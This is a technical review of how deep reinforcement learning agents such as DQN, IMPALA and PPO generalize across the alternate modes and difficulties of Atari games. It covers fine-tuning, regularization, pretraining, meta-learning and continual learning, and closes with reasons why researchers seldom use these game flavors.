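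In Space Invaders' mode 9, the aliens are invisible except for a brief moment after the player hits one, so the player has to remember where they are. DQN's short memory may explain why the plain agents, the regularized agents and the agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames all end between 567 and 583 points. The regularized agents average 583.0 after fine-tuning and the plain agents 574.1, but this difference is not evidence that regularization helps. If memory limits the score, better starting weights can help the agent reach that limit sooner but can't raise it.

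### Counting the default frames

For someone who wants an agent for a single flavor and has no trained agent to start from, fine-tuning should be compared with training from scratch for 100 million frames. On that budget, Freeway is the only game where there is a clear reason to start training in the default flavor.

Fine-tuning for several target flavors requires only one 50-million-frame run in the default flavor. For n targets, fine-tuning takes (50 + 50n) million frames in total, while training from scratch for 100 million frames in each takes 100n million. For the three Space Invaders targets, fine-tuning reaches about the same scores with 200 million frames instead of 300 million.

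More generally, let D be the cost of default training, F the cost of fine-tuning in one flavor and S the cost of training there from scratch. Fine-tuning is cheaper when D + nF < nS, or when

n > D / (S − F)

If S and F are both 50 million, fine-tuning doesn't save frames, however many targets there are, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better scores. Its scores are better in eight of the nine flavors, but getting them takes an extra 50 million frames.

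Shorter fine-tuning saves more frames. After 10 million frames of fine-tuning in each of the three Space Invaders target flavors, the regularized agents scored 93%, 94% and 100% as much as agents trained from scratch for 50 million. Producing all three agents this way takes 80 million frames, including 50 million of pretraining, compared with 150 million from scratch. This approach would work poorly for Hero, where the regularized agents' scores after 10 million frames were about a quarter of the 50-million-frame scratch score in both flavors.

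With Rusu and colleagues' setup, fine-tuning could greatly reduce the training needed to cover every flavor of a game. Space Invaders has 31 flavors besides the default. Training one default expert and fine-tuning it separately for each of the others would take 200 + 31 × 10 = 510 million steps, while training 31 experts from scratch would take 31 × 200 = 6,200 million. These totals don't show whether the fine-tuned agents would play as well as those trained from scratch, and a search over training settings would multiply both totals.

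D is zero for anyone who already has a default-trained agent. But the best default player may not be the right agent to reuse, since regularization lowered the default scores. Someone who wants both the best default player and the best starting point for new flavors may have to train two agents, which adds another 50 million frames of training. The first round of training can also cover several flavors, as *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* does with a different algorithm, IMPALA.

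### Keeping some layers and resetting others

Fine-tuning can reuse only part of the network, keeping the first few layers and giving the rest new random weights. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* applies this procedure to the Atari games Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. It trains a parent network, copies the first k layers into a child network and resets the others. The child then trains on either the same game or a different one, with the copied layers either frozen or trainable.

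Freezing the copied layers is a narrower test, because the agent can succeed only if the features learned in the original flavor are already good enough for the new one. If those layers can keep training, their features only need to be a good starting point.

The natural place to split a DQN is between its three convolutional layers and its two fully connected layers. The convolutional layers have only about 78,000 of the network's 1.69 million weights, so keeping just those layers discards 95% of the trained weights.

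Farebrother and his co-authors found that reusing the whole regularized network usually worked best, and they said this advantage held "consistently". Hero m2d0 is an exception. After 50 million target frames, agents that kept only the convolutional layers averaged 455.2, while agents that kept the whole network averaged 211.0. The 455.2 average is also higher than the scores of 326.1 and 323.5 from training from scratch.

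In that flavor, the filters were apparently useful and the old fully connected layers hindered learning. This is plausible because the game starts at level 10, where enemies and walls look much as they did in earlier levels but the route through the maze is new. An agent that still assigns high values to its old routes has to unlearn them before it collects useful data. But Hero's scores vary so much between runs that one flavor is weak evidence for a rule about when to reset.

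For Freeway's m1d1, it makes sense to do the opposite and keep the fully connected layers. The agent's preference for going up lies partly in those layers, and this preference leads it to its first reward. Resetting them makes the chicken wander randomly again. A practical procedure would be to try both versions for 10 million frames and continue with the better one, counting both trials in the budget.

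### Why regularized agents adapt faster

Farebrother et al. suggest that regularization produces more general features, which the agent can reuse. They also offer a simpler explanation for Freeway, that an agent biased toward moving up reaches the far side sooner and so has rewards to learn from.

The zero-shot scores give an estimate of the size of this effect. A Freeway game lasts 2 minutes and 16 seconds, or 8,160 frames, so a million frames contain about 122 games. In m1d1, an unregularized agent starts at 0.1 crossings per game and a regularized one at 4.4. If they kept playing as they did in evaluation, they would earn about 12 and 540 rewards, respectively, over those million frames. With so many more successes in its replay buffer, the regularized agent would unsurprisingly learn faster, even without a better understanding of traffic.

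The spread of the plain agents' scores also fits this account. They averaged 17.4 after 50 million frames, with a standard deviation of 11.4, while the regularized agents all finished very close to 25.4. Most likely, some plain agents had learned to cross well and one or two had barely started to learn.

But better starting play cannot explain the results in the other games, where something about the regularized agents' weights made them easier to train. In Space Invaders m1d1, the two sets of agents started with similar scores, 140.4 and 146.0, but after ten million frames of training, the plain agents scored 482.6 and the regularized agents 656.7. In Breakout, the regularized agents started lower, at 31.0 against 43.4, but scored far higher after the same amount of training.

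More general features would be one such property. If a filter responds to any falling object instead of one exact arrangement of bombs and shields, the later layers have less to relearn. The layer-reuse results don't settle this, because copying the whole network usually worked better than copying only the filters, and the fully connected layers also contain features. A direct test would copy the convolutional layers from unregularized and regularized parents into otherwise identical fresh networks. If the networks with regularized filters learned faster, the filters would be the cause.

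Another possibility is that the regularized networks had lost less of their ability to learn. A network that has trained for a long time can learn new tasks more slowly than a fresh one would, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that units in DQN's hidden layers can get stuck at zero. Each unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum is negative on every screen, the unit contributes nothing and receives no correction from the prediction error, so it cannot recover by itself.

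Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −5 for a useful new screen, and changes elsewhere in the network raise it by 0.01 per update. The unit stays inactive for 500 updates. If smaller weights had kept the sum at −0.5, it would stay inactive for only 50. An L2 penalty cannot activate the unit by itself, because shrinking all its weights by the same proportion leaves the sum negative, but it can keep the sum closer to zero so that other changes activate the unit sooner.

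*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, the 2026 study of pretraining, provides similar evidence, but for language models. For DQN the evidence is mixed. Plain fine-tuning in Hero m2d0 did clearly worse than a fresh network, as we would expect if the fine-tuned network had lost plasticity. But in all three Space Invaders flavors, the plain agents beat fresh networks trained for the same 50 million frames in the target flavor, so the plain agents' networks could evidently still learn.

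An experimenter could measure plasticity without playing any game. After default training, she would train copies of the plain and regularized networks to match the outputs of the same random network on a fixed set of screens, and record how fast the errors fall. If the regularized copies learned much faster, their advantage would be unlikely to come from general features of Atari games. Counting silent units and comparing weight sizes would help explain the result.

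### Losing a skill before using it

In Breakout, the plain agents' scores unexpectedly fell early in fine-tuning. They scored 43.4 before training with invisible bricks and 11.5 after 10 million frames of it, while agents trained from scratch for as long scored 17.7. The drop is about 4.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the end of fine-tuning, the plain agents' scores had recovered to 69.1.

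*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes a way this can happen. A pretrained agent may be good at a part of the new task that it does not reach early in fine-tuning. Training on the part it does reach changes the shared weights, and the agent loses the skill before it gets to use it. The study found that this forgetting was common and often catastrophic.

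In Breakout, fine-tuning might damage the agent's ability to keep a fast ball in play once most of the wall is gone. If the agent loses several balls early on, its replay buffer fills with slow balls and nearly intact walls, and updates on those screens can make its value estimates for fast balls less accurate. Random moves from a restarted exploration schedule would make this worse at first, but they wouldn't fully explain the damage. The buffer holds 5 million frames of play, so moves from the first million frames would have left it well before the test at 10 million frames.

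A second cause is that fine-tuning has to change nearly all of the network's estimates, including those for situations where the right action has not changed. Rusu and colleagues point out that even a local change in a game's dynamics can change values everywhere, because each value is a sum of future rewards.

In Freeway, for example, a default agent that makes 31.4 evenly spaced crossings per game earns one reward every 52 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the end of the game, the value of standing at the bottom of the road is about 1.47. An agent that makes 25.4 crossings in m1d0 needs 64 decisions for each, which lowers the value of the same position to about 1.11. The agent's value estimate for this position therefore has to fall by about 0.36, even when no vehicle is near.

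The gap between a good and a bad action is much smaller than that. On an empty road, waiting for one decision delays every later reward by one step, which multiplies the value of 1.47 by 0.99 and lowers it by only about 0.015. If the correction of 0.36 is 5% larger for "up" than for "wait", the agent starts to prefer waiting and plays worse, even though its estimates are more accurate overall.

The regularized Breakout agents' scores rose from 31.0 to 48.2, with no such fall at the points measured. Perhaps their estimates changed more evenly across actions, or perhaps they never had the fragile skill, since they began with a lower score. To test these explanations, an experimenter could save screens from long rallies before fine-tuning and check at intervals which action the network assigns the highest value on them.

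Standard methods for retaining knowledge reduced forgetting in the 2024 study. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, they raised the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 points to over 10,000 with one type of character. One common method penalizes distance from the old weights θᵢ⁰:

λ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Ordinary L2 regularization pulls every weight toward zero, and so away from the value it learned in the default flavor. This penalty pulls each weight back toward that value. If a weight was 1 after training in the default flavor and fine-tuning has moved it to 1.2, ordinary L2 acts on the full 1.2, while this penalty acts only on the change of 0.2.

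Keeping the old weights could help in Breakout but would probably hurt in Hero m2d0, where discarding most of them worked better. If the replay buffer also keeps records from the default flavor, it could contain nearly identical Freeway screens that lead to different outcomes, because the default and m4d0 have the same sprites. DQN would then learn a compromise between those outcomes.

Fine-tuning can also make an agent forget how to play the default game. If the user knows which flavor the agent will face, she can simply keep the old weights in a separate file. A single agent that must play both flavors without being told which one it is playing needs some form of retention or joint training.

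### Comparisons that are still missing

The study compares regularized fine-tuning with unregularized training from scratch. It should also include agents trained from scratch in the target flavor with dropout and L2. If regularization stayed on during fine-tuning, this comparison would show how much of the gain comes from regularization alone, without default training. Regularization lowered performance in the default games, which suggests that these agents would do worse than ordinary scratch agents, at least within 50 million frames, but the scratch results in Breakout are noisy enough that this prediction could be wrong.

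Fine-tuning from an earlier default checkpoint would test whether regularization does more than slow learning. Unregularized Freeway agents crossed more often in m1d0 early in default training than at the end, so their early weights may also adapt faster. With the saved checkpoints, fine-tuning one checkpoint from each of five runs for 10 million frames in each of the nine flavors would take only 450 million frames. If a checkpoint from 10 million default frames adapted as well as the regularized agents, the total training for n targets would fall from 50 + 50n to 10 + 50n million frames.

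Separate runs of dropout and L2 would also help distinguish between explanations here. L2 should matter most under the plasticity explanation, because it shrinks the weights, whereas dropout should matter at least as much as L2 if the benefit comes from spreading estimates across many units. Five runs of each method alone in the four games would require 40 new training runs in the default flavor, or 2 billion frames. Fine-tuning these agents for 10 million frames in their target flavors would add 90 short runs, or 900 million frames. Outside Hero, 10 million frames are enough for a first answer, because the combined treatment had its clearest advantage at that point.

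## Training on several flavors before or during the test

Regularization cannot make up for training on a single flavor, but an experimenter can train the agent on several flavors of a game and test it on others. The training and test sets can then come from the same source, as in supervised learning.

### Pretraining IMPALA on several flavors of one game

In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2023), Ali Taïga, Agarwal and colleagues, including Farebrother and Bellemare, pretrained an agent on several flavors of a game, then fine-tuned it on flavors it had never played.

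Their algorithm came from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which separates playing from learning. Many copies of the agent, called actors, play at the same time and send short stretches of play to a central learner. The learner updates both a policy, which gives each action a probability, and an estimate of each situation's value.

The actors copy the learner's weights only at intervals, so the gameplay they send comes from a slightly older policy. To correct for this, IMPALA weights each record by the same kind of probability ratio that PPO uses, capped at 1. If an actor chose "up" with probability 0.8 and the learner now assigns it 0.4, the weight is 0.5. If the learner assigns it 0.9, the ratio is 1.125, so the weight is capped at 1.

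Training on several flavors at once needs almost no change to this algorithm, since different actors can play different flavors. The same approach works less well with whole games. *IMPALA* trained one network on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and a human 100%, its mean score was 176.9%, while separate networks for each game averaged 957.6%. Most Atari games look different and have different rules, so they compete for the network's weights. Flavors of one game share most of their rules and sprites, which should reduce the competition.

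Ali Taïga and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of pretraining data, agents generalized better when the data came from more flavors. Suppose the total is 200 million frames. An agent trained on one flavor gets all 200 million there, while an agent trained on eight gets only 25 million in each. If the second agent still does better in a ninth flavor, the variety must have outweighed the reduced practice in each one.

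They also found that the advantage can remain after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, the usual length of a training run for a whole game. In the DQN study, by contrast, the regularized agents had lost much of their lead after 50 million frames. Where the advantage lasts through 200 million frames, varied pretraining probably produced features that training in the target flavor alone does not, since the other agents should overcome a mere head start in that time.

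The third finding is that larger networks become important as the number of variants grows. A network that plays several flavors has to give different values to similar screens, and each added flavor means more such distinctions to learn. In the earlier Freeway example, standing at the bottom of the road was worth about 1.47 in the default and 1.11 in m1d0. A network trained only on the default can learn a single value for that position, but one trained on both flavors has to recognize the flavor from the traffic.

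### Deciding which flavors to hold out

Training on more flavors can improve test performance without teaching the agent anything more general. A larger training set is more likely to include a flavor very close to the test flavor, so the agent may do well because it has practiced nearly the same game.

This effect could be large in Space Invaders. The game's 16 modes are the possible combinations of four on/off changes, so each mode has four neighbors that differ from it by one change. If an agent trains on eight modes chosen at random from the 15 not used for testing, the probability that at least one is a neighbor of the test mode is 1 − C(11,8)/C(15,8), or 97.4%.

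To control for this, the experimenter can train a separate agent on each training mode, each with the full budget, and find which agent does best in each test mode. If the multi-flavor agent beats that agent, similarity between one training mode and the test mode does not explain its success.

The experimenter can also choose the split to test a specific kind of generalization. Training on modes 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 (the default and the four single changes) and testing on the other eleven shows how well the agent handles combinations of changes it has encountered separately. Training on modes 0 to 7 and testing on 8 to 15, where the aliens are invisible, shows how it copes with a change it has never encountered. A random split mixes the two kinds of difficulty, so a good average score could hide complete failure at one of them.

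Combinations are worth testing separately because Rusu and colleagues had limited success fine-tuning default experts on them. They suggest that a curriculum of several variants could help by letting the agent transfer from more than one source, though it would complicate training.

### Pretraining on many games

Pretraining can also cover many games in their default flavors and leave the alternate flavors for the test. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues did this in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022), training a Q-network on recorded play from 40 games. A network trained without playing can overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in the recordings, and no new play corrects the error. They used conservative Q-learning, a family of methods that adds a penalty to hold such estimates down.

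They then let the agent play and learn in new variants, following the protocol of Farebrother and his co-authors. The agent clearly outperformed agents trained from scratch, and also a single-game DQN agent that had 16 times as much data. Comparing it with the same network pretrained on only the target game's default flavor would show how much of the improvement comes from the other games and how much from the larger network and the recorded play.

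*Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared different ways to learn from such recordings. Its Atari Pre-training Benchmark uses 10 million transitions from 50 games, or 200,000 per game. The transitions come from DQN agents in the first fifth of their training, so they include both good and bad play. Every method trains the same 50-layer image network, a ResNet-50.

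The tests use three sets of games that differ increasingly from the training data. The first is the same 50 games used in training. The second is ten new games, rather than new modes or difficulties, of familiar types, such as Assault, another shooting game. The third is five games with unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking colored tiles in Klax.

For each test, Kim and colleagues froze the image network and trained new final layers on top of it, either by imitating 50,000 frames of expert play or by reinforcement learning over 50,000 interactions. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over the middle half of the results. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is DQN's level in the first two groups of games, or the level of a Rainbow agent after 2 million steps in the third. The third group's scores are therefore not comparable with the others.

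| What the network learned to do | Same games: imitation / RL | Similar games: imitation / RL | Unfamiliar tasks: imitation / RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | −0.01 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Match altered copies of an image | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.14 |
| Match an image to a later one | 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.08 |
| Predict the player's action | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.23 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.07 |
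| Estimate action values | 0.33 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.07 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that learning from rewards helps most in the games used for pretraining and loses its advantage elsewhere, while learning how objects look and move helps everywhere. The imitation scores fit this conclusion well. In the reinforcement learning test, which is closer to fine-tuning a DQN agent, the network that estimated action values also had the best score (0.18) in the similar games. Small differences in this test mean little with three runs per method, but the scores give no reason to prefer other objectives for transfer between flavors.

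They did run a side test on one alternate mode in each of 21 games. The ranking of methods was much like that for the original games, with learning from rewards again the best. They take this to mean that changing the mode leaves an agent in nearly the same environment, and compare it to training a cleaning robot in one house and then changing only the color and shape of the objects there.

That conclusion is too strong, because a ranking shows which features are most useful, not whether the old policy still works. Default-trained DQN agents made 31.4 crossings in default Freeway but only 0.2 in m1d0, so their policy transferred poorly between the two flavors. Kim and colleagues discarded the old policy before each test by training new final layers. The two results are compatible if a network's features transfer to a new mode much better than its policy does.

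Anyone repeating the side test would also have to work out which modes it used. The list gives mode 7 for Breakout, but the ALE numbers Breakout's modes in steps of four, so 7 is not a valid mode. The numbers may instead be positions in each game's list of modes. The 9 given for Space Invaders would then mean invisible aliens with moving shields if the count starts at 0, or invisible aliens without moving shields if it starts at 1.

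Replacing the mixed recordings in the pretraining set with expert play improved results in the same games but did little for new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that expert play is repetitive, so the network sees too few different situations. An experimenter pretraining on several flavors might therefore want to keep early, clumsy play in the data.

They also found that the ResNet-50 did better than a smaller 18-layer network in the same games and in similar ones. But when they trained complete agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, a network with only three convolutional layers often beat the ResNet-50. A larger network seems to help when it has enough varied data, which fits the finding that size becomes important as the number of flavors grows.

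### Training for fast adaptation

In joint training, the network learns to play all its training flavors well and the experimenter hopes that it will adapt quickly to a new one. Meta-learning makes quick adaptation the training goal. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) searches for weights θ that minimize

Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

Here Lᵢ is the loss in flavor i, ∇Lᵢ is its gradient and α is the step size. The expression in brackets is the network's weights after one update in that flavor. Joint training minimizes Σ Lᵢ(θ), the total loss before that update.

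Joint training and MAML can give very different weights. Suppose the network has one weight w, and the losses in two flavors are ½w² and 4.5(w − 2)², so the best weight is 0 in the first flavor and 2 in the second. Joint training settles at 1.8, because the same error adds nine times as much loss in the second flavor. But with a step size of 0.1, one update removes 90% of the error in the second flavor and only 10% in the first. MAML therefore settles at 0.2, close to the best weight for the first flavor, where learning is slower. One update then takes the weight to 0.18 in the first flavor or 1.82 in the second. Starting from 1.8, one update in the first flavor would only bring the weight down to 1.62.

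Reptile is a simpler method with a similar aim. It runs several ordinary updates in one flavor, moves the starting weights a fraction of the way toward the updated weights, and repeats this with another flavor. If the updates change a weight from 1 to 1.4 and the fraction is 0.1, the new starting weight is 1.04.

Farebrother and his co-authors report that neither MAML nor Reptile gave positive results in their setting. In a broader comparison, *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) found that joint pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-learning. Joint pretraining is also simpler and needs less computation.

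Their Atari tasks were whole games. The agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps in each of five new ones, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. No method had a consistent advantage, and agents trained from scratch were competitive in all five games. Pretraining with Reptile on ten games helped in Assault but did worse than training from scratch in Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. The scratch agents also had an easier job in games with few actions, because they chose only among each game's own actions, while the pretrained agents chose among 18, some of which did nothing.

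The closest match to flavors in Mandi and colleagues' study is CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. They pretrained PPO agents on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then gave them 2 million steps in each of 20 new levels. Joint pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave the best results at all three sizes, ahead of Reptile. It also clearly beat training from scratch. Zero-shot scores improved with more training levels.

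Meta-learning may still help with flavors. Mandi and colleagues restrict their main finding to different tasks, not variations of one task, and acknowledge that many earlier studies found meta-learning effective for variations. They also assume that an agent can tell which task it faces from a single observation, which is not true for some flavors. Freeway's m1d0 and m1d1 probably look the same until the first collision, and Space Invaders with invisible aliens may look like the default at first.

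This matters most for PEARL, one of the methods they tested, which summarizes recent play and feeds the summary to the agent so that it can identify its task. PEARL failed to adapt to new Atari games and robot tasks. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the robot tasks looked so different from one another that the agent never had to learn to use the summary. It would have to use the summary to distinguish flavors that look alike but have different penalties or speeds. Training PEARL on Freeway flavors with both collision penalties would be a fairer test of the idea.

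### Learning one mode after another

In continual learning, the agent trains on the flavors one at a time, rather than together as in the setups described so far. The experimenter measures how quickly it learns each new flavor and how well it still plays the old ones.

Sun and colleagues trained PPO agents on modes 0 to 9 of Space Invaders and, separately, on modes 0 to 6 of Freeway, with one million steps in each mode. At the default four frames per step, that is 4 million frames per mode, less than a tenth of the frames the DQN agents had in the default flavor. They took the two sequences of modes from a 2024 study by Malagon and colleagues, whose network grows with each new mode and uses attention to draw on the policies it has learned.

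Two of the three measures are average performance and forgetting. Average performance is the final agent's mean score over all the modes. Forgetting is the agent's score in a mode just after training there minus its score in that mode at the end of the sequence. For example, if an agent scored 0.9 in mode 1 just after training in it and 0.3 after training in the last mode, its forgetting is 0.6.

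Forward transfer compares how fast an agent learns a mode with how fast a fresh network learns it. If A is the agent's average score during training in the mode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and B is the fresh network's, forward transfer is

(A − B) / (1 − B)

With A = 0.7 and B = 0.4, the result is 0.5, so the agent gained half of what was left to gain. A negative result means the earlier training hurt performance.

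Sun and colleagues compared five methods. "Reset" starts each mode with random weights, and "fine-tune" keeps training the same network. ProgressiveNet adds a new network for each mode and connects it to the old ones. PackNet reserves some weights for each mode and freezes them afterwards. FAME is their own method. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Method | Freeway: average | Freeway: forward transfer | Space Invaders: average | Space Invaders: forward transfer |
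|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.16 (0.18) | 0 | 0.10 (0.22) | 0 |
| Fine-tune | 0.21 (0.17) | 0.53 | 0.61 (0.41) | 0.65 |
| ProgressiveNet | 0.39 (0.25) | 0.21 | 0.61 (0.03) | 0.06 |
| PackNet | 0.41 (0.24) | 0.18 | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.17 |
| FAME | 0.90 (0.12) | 0.68 | 0.96 (0.02) | 0.63 |

The reset agents are effectively another zero-shot test, because the final network has trained only in the last mode. If the scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that scored 1 in the last mode and 0 in the others would average 0.14 (1/7) in Freeway and 0.10 (1/10) in Space Invaders. The actual averages are 0.16 and 0.10. The standard errors are so large that this match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if a policy trained in one mode rarely works in another.

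Fine-tuning has high forward transfer in both games, so starting from the weights learned in earlier modes speeds up learning. In a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks, fine-tuning hurt learning, with a forward transfer of −0.27. Sun and colleagues suggest that it works better in the games because the modes share dynamics and goals, which supports Machado and colleagues' expectation of less negative transfer between flavors.

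In Freeway, the fine-tuned agents learned new modes quickly but forgot earlier ones, finishing with an average of only 0.21 over all seven. ProgressiveNet and PackNet cannot forget because they store the old weights, so their low averages must come from learning the modes less well.

FAME uses one network to learn the current mode and another, the meta learner, to collect what the agent has learned so far. At the start of each mode, the program briefly tests the previous mode's network, the meta learner and a random network, and starts from the best. If the meta learner does best, the new network also imitates it for the first 50,000 steps. After each mode, the program stores 20,000 situations and the actions the agent took in them, then trains the meta learner to reproduce the stored actions from all modes so far.

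Much of FAME's high average may therefore come from keeping old data, which the fine-tuned agents do not have. Its buffer holds 200,000 records, exactly enough for ten modes, so it never discards anything in either sequence. In Space Invaders, its forward transfer is no better than plain fine-tuning's. The trial of the three candidates lasts only 1,200 steps, or 80 seconds of play at four frames per step, which is less than one game of Freeway.

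Sun and colleagues leave forgetting out of the Atari results because it is zero by design for two of the methods. They report it for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, where DQN agents went through sequences of seven tasks. On a normalized scale, forgetting was 0.72 for FAME and 1.26 for fine-tuning. When a game came up again, the program chose the meta learner as the starting point 95.1% of the time.

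The order of the modes probably affects all these numbers. The paper lists the modes in numerical order, which is presumably also the training order. If so, the Space Invaders agent has already encountered each of mode 7's three changes separately by the time it reaches that mode. An agent that started with mode 7 would have a harder first task, but might then learn the simpler modes easily. Sun and colleagues used ten random sequences for MinAtar. Doing the same with modes would show how much the forward transfer depends on their order.

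### Choosing a design

Each way of using several flavors leaves the tester with a different choice and needs a different agent for comparison.

| Design | What the tester chooses | Question it answers | Agent to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on several flavors, test on others | Number of training flavors and which to hold out | Does variety help in a flavor the agent has never played? | Best single-flavor agent with the same total frames |
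| Pretraining on many games, test on alternate flavors | Games, learning objective and layers to freeze | Which features of Atari games in general are useful in a new flavor? | Same network pretrained on the target game's default |
| Meta-learning | Updates allowed in the new flavor | Is it worth training for fast adaptation? | Joint training followed by fine-tuning |
| One flavor after another | Order and frames per flavor | Can the agent learn new flavors and keep the old ones? | Joint training on all the flavors with the same total frames |

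Space Invaders has enough modes to compare three of these designs on equal terms, with 160 million frames of training per agent. One agent could train on eight modes jointly, a second could use Reptile on the same eight, and a third could train in each of them in turn for 20 million frames. A fourth would train only in the default mode. The tester would then run all four agents in the other eight modes, first zero-shot and then with 10 million frames of fine-tuning in each. Five runs of each agent would take 3.2 billion frames of pretraining and 1.6 billion of fine-tuning.

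## How much the benchmark has been used, and why not more

At least seven studies have run agents on alternate game modes or difficulty settings since 2018. After Farebrother et al., Rusu et al. used them to study fine-tuning. Kumar et al., Ali Taïga et al. and Kim et al. used them to study pretraining, and Malagon et al. and Sun et al. used them to study continual learning.

At least seven papers have used the flavors. The list comes from research on transfer, where such experiments are most likely to appear, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all Atari papers use them.

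### Citing the study and running the flavors

A citation count would not show how much the benchmark has been used, because researchers can cite *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* without running an agent on a flavor. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), for example, cites it as evidence that policies do badly in slightly changed environments, and other researchers may cite it for its results on dropout. Researchers can also change a game's mode and cite only the 2017 paper that introduced the switches.

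Checking the experiments themselves would give a better estimate. Someone could draw 100 papers at random from those that train agents in the ALE and check each paper's settings or code for a changed mode or difficulty. If none of the 100 had changed either, the share of all such papers that do would very likely be below 3%.

Kirk and colleagues write that much reinforcement learning research uses benchmarks such as Atari, which evaluate a policy in exactly the environment where it trained. That habit alone doesn't show how rarely researchers use the alternate modes, so low use remains an inference.

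### What two Atari papers from 2026 adopted

The 2017 release introduced sticky actions along with the switches, but two 2026 papers adopted only the sticky actions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills lasting many steps and chooses between these and single joystick actions. They trained it on ten hard games with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal, as Machado and his earlier co-authors had recommended. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) presents a way to shrink DQN's replay buffer by storing summaries of older play. They used twelve games and sticky actions, but only the reduced action set.

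Neither paper lists a mode or difficulty among its settings, and Panahi and colleagues describe their list of environment settings as complete. The ALE starts a game in its default mode and difficulty unless the program sets others, so both groups probably used the defaults throughout.

Two papers are very little evidence about a whole field. Even in a random sample of two, finding no alternate flavors would be compatible with as many as 78% of all papers using them. These two aren't a random sample, since both come from the University of Alberta, where Farebrother did his study, and Machado is an author of both the DQN study and the Wayfarer paper. These researchers know about the flavors, so unfamiliarity can't be why they used the defaults.

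A better explanation is that they could answer their main questions without a new flavor. An experimenter can test in the default game whether a small replay buffer works as well as a large one. Lintunen and Machado also claim that Wayfarer's skills generalize to unseen settings, which is closer to what flavors test, but they found those settings within a default game. They took skills from the first 800,000 frames (0.4%) of training, when the agent had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, and ran them in later rooms. One skill still moved right and climbed down ladders, another still moved left along ropes, and both avoided deadly skulls. They describe their evidence for the usefulness of skills as anecdotal. Researchers can run a test like this without changing flavor in any game that reveals new rooms as the player advances.

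### Published scores and software defaults

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* points out that Machado and colleagues published benchmark scores with sticky actions in 2017 but none for the new flavors. The DQN study reported the first results for the flavors, covering 13 of the 414.

Published scores save researchers a great deal of training. Lintunen and Machado took their scores for Rainbow and a related agent, IQN, from DQN Zoo, a collection of reference agents from Google DeepMind. Retraining both agents in ten games, with five runs of 200 million frames each, would have taken 20 billion frames. However, the DQN Zoo agents trained without sticky actions, with reduced action sets and with information about lost lives. Lintunen and Machado acknowledge that these differences may favor the older agents. A researcher who wants to compare a new agent with Rainbow or IQN in an alternate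 flavor will usually have to train the older agent as well.

Software defaults probably matter as much. A researcher who changes nothing in Dopamine or Gymnasium's v5 games gets sticky actions and the default flavor. Panahi and colleagues list a repeat probability of 0.25, a frame skip of 4 and the reduced action set, which are all v5 defaults. They may have chosen these settings deliberately, but we would expect this match if researchers tend to keep the defaults.

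### Few flavors and no agreed split

Drawbacks of the flavors themselves may also explain why few people use them. The next table separates drawbacks that a source documents from those that are inferred. Even for the documented drawbacks, the link to low use is an inference.

| Possible reason | Evidence for the drawback |
|---|---|
| Few flavors per game | Documented: Farebrother and colleagues call an average below ten a challenge |
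| No distribution to sample from, and no standard split | Inferred from the different splits that researchers have used |
| Changes of unknown and unequal size | Partly documented: Kirk and colleagues class modes as options without an order |
| No agreed score across flavors | Inferred from the different scales of the games |
| Cost of each result | Documented: Farebrother and colleagues kept to 13 flavors so that they could average over several runs |
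| No leaderboard | Unconfirmed |

Games average 8.6 flavors, but most have four or fewer, so at most three remain for testing after training on the default. Suppose a new method beats an old one by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, but its lead varies between test variants with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 200 generated levels, the standard error of the average lead is 1.4 points, so the improvement is clear. Over three flavors, the standard error is 11.5 points, which is larger than the lead.

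This calculation applies to claims about untested variants. Running an agent in all 32 flavors of Space Invaders leaves no sampling error for that game, apart from randomness in training and play. But it is unclear what larger population those 32 fixed cases represent.

The game designers wrote a short list of flavors for each cartridge, and the list for one game has little to do with the list for another. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* proposes treating flavors as tasks from one distribution, which is a useful way to think about them, although they were not actually drawn from one.

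A standard split does not require a distribution, however. Kirk and colleagues distinguish an environment from a benchmark, which also needs an evaluation protocol that specifies which variants the agent trains on, which it is tested on and how much training it gets. The ALE supplies only the environment. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested one alternate mode per game, while Sun and colleagues trained on ten modes in sequence, so their scores can't be ranked together. Kirk and colleagues warn that when researchers choose their own protocols, slight differences can favor different methods.

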